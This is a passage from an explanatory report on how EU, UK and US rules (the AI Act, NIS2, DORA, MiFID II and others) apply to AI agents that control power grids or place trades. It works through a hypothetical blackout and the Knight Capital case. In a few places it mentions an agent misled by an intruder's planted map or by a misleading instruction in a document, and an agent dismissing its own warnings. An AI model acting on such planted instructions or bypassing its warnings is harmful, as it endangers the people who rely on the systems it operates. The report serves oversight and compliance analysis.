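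A standard exclusion of high-risk uses in the terms of service may not protect a company that sells a general-purpose AI system. Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would also consider the company's instructions and marketing. If these present the system as suitable for almost anything, or use grid control as an example, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose.

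### Reporting a serious incident

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The definition covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law; and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An operator that identifies such an incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.

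The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadline is two days after the provider learns of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other incidents. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

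The patient's death would trigger the ten-day deadline. The two-day deadline is less certain to apply, because the power came back after nine hours. An authority might call the disruption irreversible because the transformers were wrecked, but the distributor can replace them. Even a very large blackout could therefore fall outside the two-day deadline if engineers restore the supply.

If a provider must already file equivalent reports under other EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. This could apply to a distributor that builds its own agent and already reports cyber incidents under NIS2.

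### Duties on the developers of models

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, whether or not anyone uses their model in a high-risk system. They must document the model and give the companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. An integrator could use that information to find out, for example, how reliably the model detects contradictory data.

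Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for such a designation. The developer must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

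These duties concern dangers that the model could create across many uses. They do not require the developer to check the distributor's map, and the integrator and the distributor still decide which switches an agent may open.

### Fines and exemptions

Providers and operators that breach their main duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Those that mislead an authority can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extend this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. The amendments also add fines for refusing the cooperation that Article 25 requires.

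A distributor with a turnover of €2 billion could thus owe up to €60 million, while a small integrator with a turnover of €20 million would owe at most €600,000, even if the integrator made the worse mistake.

National authorities supervise infrastructure agents. The amendments put the AI Office in charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but they exclude the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. If one company supplied both the model and the grid agent, the AI Office would examine the model and a national authority would examine the agent. Developers of general-purpose models can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

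The Act provides for fines against companies but not for compensation to victims. The patient's family could complain to the authority under Article 85, but to get damages they would have to sue under product liability or negligence law. A proven breach of the Act could help their case.

Infrastructure systems are also exempt from several of the Act's provisions on individual rights and transparency. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, but this duty does not cover systems in point 2. People significantly affected by a decision based on most other Annex III systems can demand an explanation. A household that an agent disconnects has no such right under the Act, so it depends more on lawsuits to learn what happened. Providers register infrastructure systems nationally instead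 of in the EU database, which may be justified because a public list of the software that protects a grid could help attackers.

### Why the rules start late

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved them to 2 December 2027, and moved the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Cooley, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

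The official reasons are that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance unnecessarily expensive. The Commission's guidance on classification was more than three months late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, including more than 110 based in the EU. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

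In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had objected to postponing core protections while AI was changing so quickly. The lack of standards is a fair reason to wait, because a company cannot easily prove that it complies with a requirement that nobody has made specific. It is a weaker reason for the lasting exemption that many systems will gain from the delay.

Article 111(2) exempts a system from the high-risk rules if it was placed on the market before they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so an integrator that lawfully sells one unit of its agent before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same agent afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay extends it to products first sold during another 16 months, when utilities may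 buy many of their first agents. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

Because agents are updated frequently, fewer of them should remain exempt over time. Replacing an agent's model or giving it control of new equipment could well count as a significant design change, while a small repair probably would not. Integrators therefore have an unfortunate reason to postpone major improvements to old agents.

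Some rules already apply. Companies that provide or use AI must take measures to help their staff understand it, although the amendments removed the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025. The AI Office's enforcement powers and the duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system both began in August 2026.

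### The blackout in 2026 and in 2028

If the agent is a safety component and the distributor is a critical entity, it makes a large difference when the blackout happened and when the integrator first sold this type of agent.

| Question | Blackout in December 2026 | Blackout in 2028, agent first sold before 2 December 2027 and not redesigned | Blackout in 2028, newer or redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
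| Must the integrator meet the high-risk requirements? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the Act require the distributor to check its map and keep logs? | No | No | Probably for the map, yes for the logs |
| Must the integrator report the death under the Act? | No | No | Yes, within ten days |
| Do the developer's duties for its model apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Act compensate anyone? | No | No | No |

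In December 2026, a national authority could ask whether the distributor had taken any measures to train its control-room staff in AI, but could not fine the integrator under the high-risk rules for failing to check the map's date. If the developer's model had systemic risk, the developer might have to report the death to the AI Office. The family could not rely on a breach of the AI Act's logging rules to prove its case.

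With a newer agent in 2028, the authority could demand the integrator's risk assessment and test results. If the integrator never tested the agent with an old map, it would have trouble showing that it had dealt with a foreseeable risk. If it did test this and told the distributor to update the map every day, the authority would focus on the distributor, which had to follow the instructions and control its own data. Both companies could face fines if the instructions were poor and the map was months old.

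## What NIS2 requires of infrastructure companies and their directors

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to infrastructure agents until December 2027, but EU cybersecurity law may already give an authority grounds to investigate the blackout. The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2. It regulates the companies that run important services, not the software they buy, and makes their boards answerable for cybersecurity. It takes effect through national laws, which may be stricter.

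### Which companies NIS2 covers

NIS2 lists the sectors it covers in two annexes. Annex I includes energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and names electricity distributors. Annex II adds sectors such as food, chemicals and waste management. In all these sectors, the directive generally covers companies that have at least 50 staff, or whose annual turnover and total assets both exceed €10 million. It also covers some smaller companies, such as a country's only provider of an essential service.

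Large companies in Annex I are "essential entities", as are critical entities of any size. A company is large if it has at least 250 staff, or a turnover above €50 million and assets above €43 million. Most other companies under NIS2 are "important entities". Both groups must take the same kinds of security measures and report incidents by the same deadlines. Authorities can carry out random checks and regular audits on essential entities, but they act against important entities only when something suggests a breach. According to the directive's preamble, important entities need not systematically document their compliance.

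A distributor with a turnover of €2 billion would normally be an essential entity. The integrator may be outside NIS2, because the annexes do not list software makers in general. If it also runs or maintains the agent for the distributor, it may count as a managed service provider, which Annex I lists. Annex I also lists banks, but in the trading case DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, replaces NIS2's rules on risk management and reporting.

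### An incident without an attacker

Article 6 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services offered by or accessible through network and information systems. The definition does not mention an attacker. Under the preamble, companies should protect their systems against system failures and human error as well as malicious acts. The first incident report must indicate, where applicable, whether the company suspects a malicious act, which implies that incidents can have other causes.

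An agent's own mistake can therefore be an incident. If an agent deletes the distributor's switching records, it has plainly compromised data. The blackout is slightly harder to classify, because electricity reaches customers through wires, not a computer. The distributor could argue that its computers stayed available throughout and carried out the agent's commands. But a modern distributor supplies power through a digital control system, and those commands made the service unavailable to 40,000 customers. An authority would probably find this enough to classify the blackout as an incident.

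The out-of-date map is a weaker basis for calling the event an incident, because integrity usually means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the data, and an intact map can still describe last year's network.

Companies must report only significant incidents, meaning those that have caused or could cause severe disruption of the service, severe financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. The directive gives no figures for electricity, but the preamble mentions the duration and the number of people affected. Under a separate Commission regulation for cloud companies and some other digital businesses, an incident is significant if it involves any death, or a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower. The blackout would exceed both thresholds, although they do not apply to a distributor.

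If a supervisor stopped the agent just before it opened the switch, the event would be a near miss, which the distributor may report voluntarily. An agent that merely makes a poor decision, such as buying an expensive spare part, has not caused an incident.

### Security measures for an agent

Article 21 requires companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems. What is proportionate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the company's size and exposure, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. The article lists ten kinds of measure but does not mention AI agents, so companies and authorities have to work out how each one applies to them. A reasonable reading for a switching agent would be as follows.

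| Required measure | What it could mean for the agent |
|---|---|
| Access control | Its own account, access only to the switches it needs, and a limit on how many customers it can cut off without approval |
| Asset management | A list of all agents, including those that arrive in software updates, and of the data they read |
| Supply chain security | A contract that makes the integrator announce model changes and hand over logs quickly |
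| Secure purchasing, development and maintenance | A trial of each new version on a simulated network before it controls live switches |
| Incident handling | A way to stop the agent at once, and a record of what it read and did |
| Business continuity | Staff who can still switch lines manually, and backups of the agent's settings and data |
| Checks that the measures work | Regular tests with missing, wrong and out-of-date maps |

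Access control also matters after an accident. If the agent works through the supervisor's account, the control system's records may not show whether the agent or the supervisor opened the switch.

Checks on suppliers are harder, because the integrator is the distributor's direct supplier but the model's developer often is not. Article 21 requires companies to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, while the preamble only suggests looking further down the chain. But a developer can change how the agent behaves by replacing its model, even if the integrator edits no code. The distributor therefore has good reason to require the integrator to pass on notice of such changes. The distributor keeps its own duties under NIS2 even when it outsources the work.

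The more a company relies on its agent, the more it needs continuity plans. After the blackout, a careful distributor would switch the agent off until the company understood what had happened. If too few of its staff could still operate the network manually, it would have to choose between recovering slowly and using an agent it had reason to distrust.

An authority can act on weak security measures before anyone is harmed, for example by ordering the distributor to reduce the agent's permissions after a routine audit. The distributor could object that a precaution was out of proportion to the risk, but that argument would hardly work for checking the map's date, which costs very little.

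### What directors must do

Under Article 20, a company's management body must approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how the company carries them out. Its members must also take training so that they can recognise risks and judge how the company manages them. Member states must make it possible to hold management bodies liable when the company breaches Article 21.

A board that approved a security policy when the agent only drafted plans would have difficulty showing proper oversight if nobody told it that the agent now operated switches. This is true even though the directive does not require a board to approve every piece of software. A useful board paper would set out what the agent can do without approval, what happened in tests with bad data, and how quickly staff can take over.

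NIS2 leaves the form of directors' liability largely to national law. Its preamble says that member states need not make directors liable to third parties for damage, so the ventilator patient's family would need another legal basis for suing a director. Germany's implementing law, in force since December 2025, relies on company law, which makes managers who culpably breach their duties liable to their own company. So a German distributor might claim the €2 million for its transformers from a director who had ignored warnings about the agent, if that neglect caused the damage. Companies are often reluctant to sue their own directors, so directors may face a serious risk of such claims only after the company changes owner or becomes insolvent.

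The temporary ban on managers is meant to force a company to comply, not to punish it for an accident. It applies only to essential entities, excluding public administration bodies, and an authority must take several steps first. Suppose the authority orders the distributor to limit the agent's switching rights, and the distributor does nothing. The authority must then set a deadline. If the distributor misses it, the authority can ask the competent body or court to bar the chief executive from managing the company until it complies.

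At the same stage, the authority can suspend the company's authorisation to provide the service, or ask the responsible body to do so. This threat is not very credible against a local grid company, because its customers have no other network to use. A ban on the chief executive would harm customers less, so it is the more realistic threat.

### How high the fines can go

For essential entities, national law must set the maximum fine for breaching the security or reporting duties to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. Countries may set higher maximums, and actual fines may be much lower. The distributor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €40 million, or more if it belonged to a larger group, because the percentage applies to the turnover of the whole undertaking.

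The authority must consider negligence, cooperation, earlier breaches and the harm done, including economic loss, when it sets the fine. The factories' €6 million of lost output could therefore increase the distributor's fine even where the factories cannot get compensation under negligence law.

Some conduct always counts as a serious breach under NIS2, including repeated breaches, failing to report a significant incident, and giving grossly inaccurate information about security measures or incidents. A company that tries to hide an agent's mistake may therefore turn a defensible accident into a serious breach.

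### Reporting the blackout

Suppose the agent opens the wrong switch at 2 a.m. on 1 March, and the distributor realises at once that this is a significant incident. The distributor must then send three reports to the national cyber incident response team or, in some countries, to the competent authority. The right-hand column describes the case where the distributor has no record of what the agent read or why it acted.

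| Deadline | What the report must cover | What the distributor can know |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. on 2 March (24 hours) | An early warning, with any suspicion of a malicious act and any possible cross-border effect | How many customers lost power, which switches opened, and which account sent the commands |
| 2 a.m. on 4 March (72 hours) | A first assessment of severity and impact, with any available technical signs of an intrusion | The death, the damage and the age of the map, but not whether the agent relied on that map |
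| 4 April (one month after the second report, if sent on 4 March) | A detailed description, the likely threat or root cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border effect | A probable cause, based on simulations and the switches' own records |

The hardest question on the first day is whether anyone attacked the system, because an agent misled by an old map could send the same commands as one misled by a map that an intruder planted. The distributor may report that it does not know, since the early warning needs only enough information to alert the authority and let the distributor ask for help. The response team should reply within 24 hours where possible, and must offer guidance if the distributor asks for it.

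By the third day, the distributor will probably know that its map was wrong. Reporting this as the cause would be premature, because the agent could have used a stored copy of another map or followed a misleading instruction in a document. If the integrator holds the only detailed log, the distributor needs a contract that requires the integrator to provide it within hours.

For the final report, engineers can run the same kind of simulations that experts would use in a negligence case. These may show only that the old map probably caused the incident, but Article 23 requires only a likely root cause. Simulations are less informative if the developer has since replaced the model. A company can send a progress report instead of a final one only while the incident is ongoing, and it probably no longer is once the power is back, even if the investigation is unfinished.

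The start of the reporting period could be disputed. Control room staff notice a power cut immediately, but may take it for a broken cable until someone finds the agent's commands. Better logs would shorten that delay and so start the reporting period earlier, which gives companies a slight incentive not to improve them.

Under Article 23, the "mere act of notification" must not increase a company's liability. This protects the decision to report, but does not clearly stop a claimant from using the facts in the report if a court orders its disclosure. The distributor's lawyers will therefore want to review the report before the engineers send it, which they must do within three days.

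### The Cyber Resilience Act and the agent's makers

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation, sets cybersecurity rules for manufacturers of hardware and software. The full product rules start in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready* that companies had previously disclosed weaknesses mainly through voluntary efforts.

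ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists the events that manufacturers must report as the active exploitation of a vulnerability in their product and a severe incident that affects the product's security. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the online platform for these reports. As under NIS2, manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

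The integrator of a switching agent would normally be a manufacturer under the act, though an agent that runs only as a cloud service may fall outside it. A vulnerability counts as exploited only if a malicious actor has used it, so a switching error caused by an old map does not qualify. The integrator might have to report a severe incident if the agent had failed to protect important data or functions, but that seems a strained way to describe a bad switching decision. The distributor may therefore have to report the blackout even if the integrator does not.

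If an intruder had planted a false map through a flaw in the agent, both companies would have to report. The integrator would also have to tell affected users about the flaw, which could help other distributors that run the same agent.

### Late national laws and pending changes

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline. The European Commission sent formal notices to 23 of the 27. In July 2026, it took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026) reports. According to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*, the Commission asked the court to fine each country a lump sum, plus daily penalties until it complies.

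The most visible enforcement of NIS2 so far has therefore been against governments, not companies. In a country without an implementing law, an authority cannot fine a private distributor under NIS2, although the distributor may still have duties under older national cybersecurity law.

The EU is also considering changes to NIS2. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single EU entry point for reports that companies now send separately under several laws. Member states' position of October 2026 would instead give each country its own entry point, alongside an EU-level information point, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

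In the first hours after a blackout, the distributor may also have duties under electricity rules and, from December 2027, the AI Act. A single form would save it some work, but would not help anyone find out what the agent had read.

A second proposal, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (January 2026), would amend NIS2 itself. One aim is to clarify the law's scope, according to Inside Privacy. The proposal would also let companies use cybersecurity certificates to help show compliance. A certificate might reassure a board that its agent resists intruders, but would be less useful against stale data unless the tests covered it. MLex's *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* reports that a parliamentary committee plans to vote on the wider framework in January 2027. Member states would have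 a year after adoption to change their laws, according to the National Law Review, so new duties are unlikely to reach companies before 2028.

### British and American reporting rules

The United Kingdom never had to adopt NIS2. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 implement the EU's earlier directive and require operators of essential services to report significant incidents within 72 hours. As under NIS2, an incident can be reportable even if no attacker caused it. In November 2025, the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to update the regulations. As introduced, the bill added a requirement to give a first notice within 24 hours, extended the regulations to managed service providers and data centres, and raised the highest fines to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It contained no equivalent of NIS2's duties on boards.

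In the United States, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but its reporting duties begin only when a final rule takes effect. The cybersecurity agency CISA proposed rules in 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. Under the proposal, companies would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

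The American act seems less suited to an agent's own mistakes, because it defines an incident as something that jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority". The distributor had authorised its agent to switch lines, so it could argue that the blackout was an accident and not a cyber incident. That argument would be weaker if the agent had exceeded its permissions, and it would fail if an intruder had taken control.

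## How financial regulation keeps the firm responsible for its agents

A bank may delegate a task to software or to a supplier, but it stays responsible for following the rules. Under the EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, an investment firm remains fully responsible for its obligations when it buys its trading software from someone else. DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, has a similar rule for technology services in general. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies the same principle to AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether they built the system or bought it.

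The bank in the trading case therefore cannot defend itself to its regulator by blaming the integrator or the developer. It also faces more specific rules than the electricity distributor does, because regulators required detailed controls on automated trading long before language models could place orders.

### Checks before and after an order

In the United States, the main rule is *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers use their access.

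Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires a broker with market access to have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. This certification is based on periodic tests of the controls, according to *Market Access Rule*, a page by FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body.

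If the bank trades through an outside broker, that broker must have its own controls. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* explains that the broker can hand over only specific regulatory controls, and only to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to apply them and is not trading for its own account. Mondaq adds that the broker with market access keeps overall responsibility even then. An agent's faulty order may therefore have to get past both the bank's and the broker's limits.

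The EU's equivalent is Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services. It applies when a computer algorithm decides things like an order's price, timing or quantity with little or no human intervention, so it covers a language model that does this as well as older software. The firm must make sure its systems are resilient, respect trading limits and don't send erroneous orders or disrupt the market. It must also tell its national authority and the trading venue that it trades this way.

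A 2017 technical standard requires the firm to test the algorithm away from the live market before launch. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch and every substantial update, and the first live trading must stay within cautious limits. If a developer replaces the model behind a trading agent, the firm should probably treat this as a substantial update.

Once the algorithm is trading, the firm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. The system must shut the algorithm off after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated person turns it back on. A trader and an independent risk team must monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The kill function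 cannot reverse a completed trade, so the limits on orders matter more.

A limit written into an agent's instructions would not satisfy these rules by itself, because the agent can misread it. Separate software has to reject any order that exceeds the limit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a mistake in a software update caused it to send millions of unintended orders and lose more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

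Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the router's servers. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers and reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. No procedure required a second person to check the installation.

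On 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, the eighth server ran the old function and kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. Within about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

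Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop an order. Staff had to monitor positions on a screen that did not show the limits, and heavy trading delayed the figures it displayed. Engineers then tried to fix the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

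### What the regulator punished

In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The SEC also censured the firm, ordered it not to break the rule again and required it to hire an independent consultant (NYU, *Knight Capital Americas LLC*).

The SEC punished Knight for its missing controls, not for losing money. It dated the violation from 14 July 2011, when firms first had to comply with the rule and more than a year before the accident, so Knight would have been in violation even if nothing had gone wrong. The SEC faulted the unconnected limits, the unchecked installation, the poor reviews and the lack of any guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Losing $460 million on a bad but authorised bet would not have broken this rule. However,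 the SEC acted only after the accident, which suggests that inspections may miss weak controls until they fail.

The penalty was about 2.6% of the loss, far less than the accident had already cost Knight's owners. The order names no individual as a respondent.

Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but had no way to test whether its other systems relied on stale data. The SEC criticised it for preventing only an exact repeat of the problem. This criticism would apply even more strongly to a firm that uses AI agents, since an agent can make a similar mistake in a different way each time.

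The EU standard, which took effect in 2018, contains a control for most of Knight's failures.

| What went wrong at Knight | What the EU standard requires |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation | A designated person reviews each material change |
| The router kept trading after it had filled the orders | The system disables an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions |
| The $2 million limit could not stop an order | The firm's systems automatically block orders that threaten its risk limits |
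| Staff had to notice the problem on a screen | Real-time alerts arrive within five seconds |
| Staff had no instructions for disconnecting the router | The firm has a kill function and staff who can use it |

Controls that depend on testing are less suited to an AI agent. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed its fault, because the same code would have failed in the same way. A trained model's responses can vary, so a bank has to rely more on limits outside the model.

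Penalties can also exceed the loss. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London, meaning to sell $58 million of shares, entered a $444 billion order. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but its systems sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. In 2024, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Citigroup £61.6 million, more than the $48 million it had lost. The trader had been able to dismiss a long list of warnings without reading them all. A bank would repeat that weakness if it let an agent dismiss its own warnings.

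### Suppliers under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) mainly deals with banks' dependence on technology companies, which trading rules do little to address. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, investment firms, insurers, payment companies, exchanges and other financial firms in the EU. Under DORA, a firm's board must approve and oversee how the firm manages technology risk, and it bears ultimate responsibility for that risk. Board members must also keep their knowledge of the subject up to date.

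DORA also prescribes terms for contracts with technology suppliers. Every contract must describe the service and where data will be processed, require the supplier to help when an incident occurs, and give the bank a right to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include measurable service levels, notice of developments that could affect the service, rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition period if the bank leaves. A bank that buys a trading agent can therefore insist on terms that an electricity distributor would have to negotiate. But DORA does not determine which company pays for a loss, so the supplier can still cap its liability by contract.

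Firms must report major technology incidents to their financial regulator. The first report is due within four hours of the firm classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second report. The first deadline can be much shorter than the 24 hours NIS2 allows.

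DORA's most unusual feature is direct oversight of critical suppliers, most of which are not financial firms. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, published the first list of 19 suppliers in November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg, Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but the list includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. A bank that uses a specialist's model through one of these cloud companies may depend as heavily on the developer as on the cloud company, but only the cloud company is directly overseen.

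The authorities can inspect a critical supplier, demand information and issue recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If it rejects a recommendation, national authorities can as a last resort order banks to stop using the service. That threat is hard to carry out against a cloud company that thousands of firms use. None of these powers compensates a bank or an investor.

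The UK has a separate regime, under which HM Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. It had designated none when Parliament's Treasury Committee reported in January 2026. Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026) notes that the committee wanted HM Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies.

### Senior managers and "reasonable steps"

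The UK also makes named people answer for what happens in their part of a firm. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out that person's responsibilities.

To penalise a senior manager under the "duty of responsibility", the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. It must judge those steps by what the manager knew or should have known at the time, not with hindsight. A manager who took reasonable steps cannot be penalised under this duty, however large the loss the agent caused. Penalties include fines, suspension and a ban from the industry.

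Regulators have already applied a closely related rule to a failure involving a supplier. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many lost access to their money. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without making sure that TSB had properly checked that claim. A manager who approves an AI agent because its integrator says it passed its tests could face the same criticism.

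The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects senior managers to be held responsible for AI in their own business areas, and doubts that they can avoid this by shifting responsibility to the head of IT or risk. So the head of trading would need to understand what a trading agent may do. According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the FCA has consulted on whether to require firms to make one named manager responsible for AI. Naming one manager would make it clear whom to ask about AI, but other managers might then give it less attention.

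It is still uncertain which steps are reasonable for managers who oversee agents. A manager cannot read every order when an agent sends thousands an hour, but could set the agent's limits, ask for tests with wrong inputs, check that someone can stop it, and respond to earlier mistakes. The Treasury Committee asked for guidance on this by the end of 2026. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among the guidance's three main subjects, but Rundle (2026), in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, complains that the guidance explains little about what the regulator expects. Vague guidance leaves honest managers exposed to liability, though a fixed checklist could protect managers who complete it and ignore an obvious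 danger.

### What regulators say about agents

British authorities do not fully agree on whether the existing rules are enough. The FCA has said that it does not plan extra regulations for AI. Its *Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance, found the existing framework a strong foundation but predicted that agents would put increasing pressure on the Senior Managers regime (Freshfields, 2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further in a June 2026 speech to central bankers, saying that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, describes this as a possible change of approach by the Bank, which had for years considered existing rules sufficient.

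Breeden also worried about a risk that controls inside one firm cannot remove. If many firms' agents react to the same event in the same way, each may stay within its limits while together they push prices sharply up or down. She suggested studying kill switches to stop trading across a whole market. She added that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

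In November 2026, the FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. Albu reports that firms must show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has and which controls would manage its risks in real time and under stress. The FCA also warned technology companies that they may need authorisation if their agents perform regulated activities such as payment services or financial advice. A developer that sells an agent directly to consumers could therefore become a regulated firm, while one that only supplies a model to a bank probably would not.

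From 2011, SR 11-7 was the US guidance on how banks should test and oversee their models, including by having people independent of a model's builders challenge it. Three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to one of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of these systems under the general rules. The regulators planned to ask for public comments on the subject.

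The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses a term from a recent executive order, but the document covers AI in general. It advises bank examiners to look at what an agent could do if it failed, rather than at how advanced it is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026). This is a sensible way to rank agents, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework contains no enforceable standards. Examiners can use it to ask better questions, but they still need an older rule to penalise a bank.

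By June 2026, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own set of questions to ask. Some state attorneys general want Congress to go further and reverse federal regulators' decision to leave agents out, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

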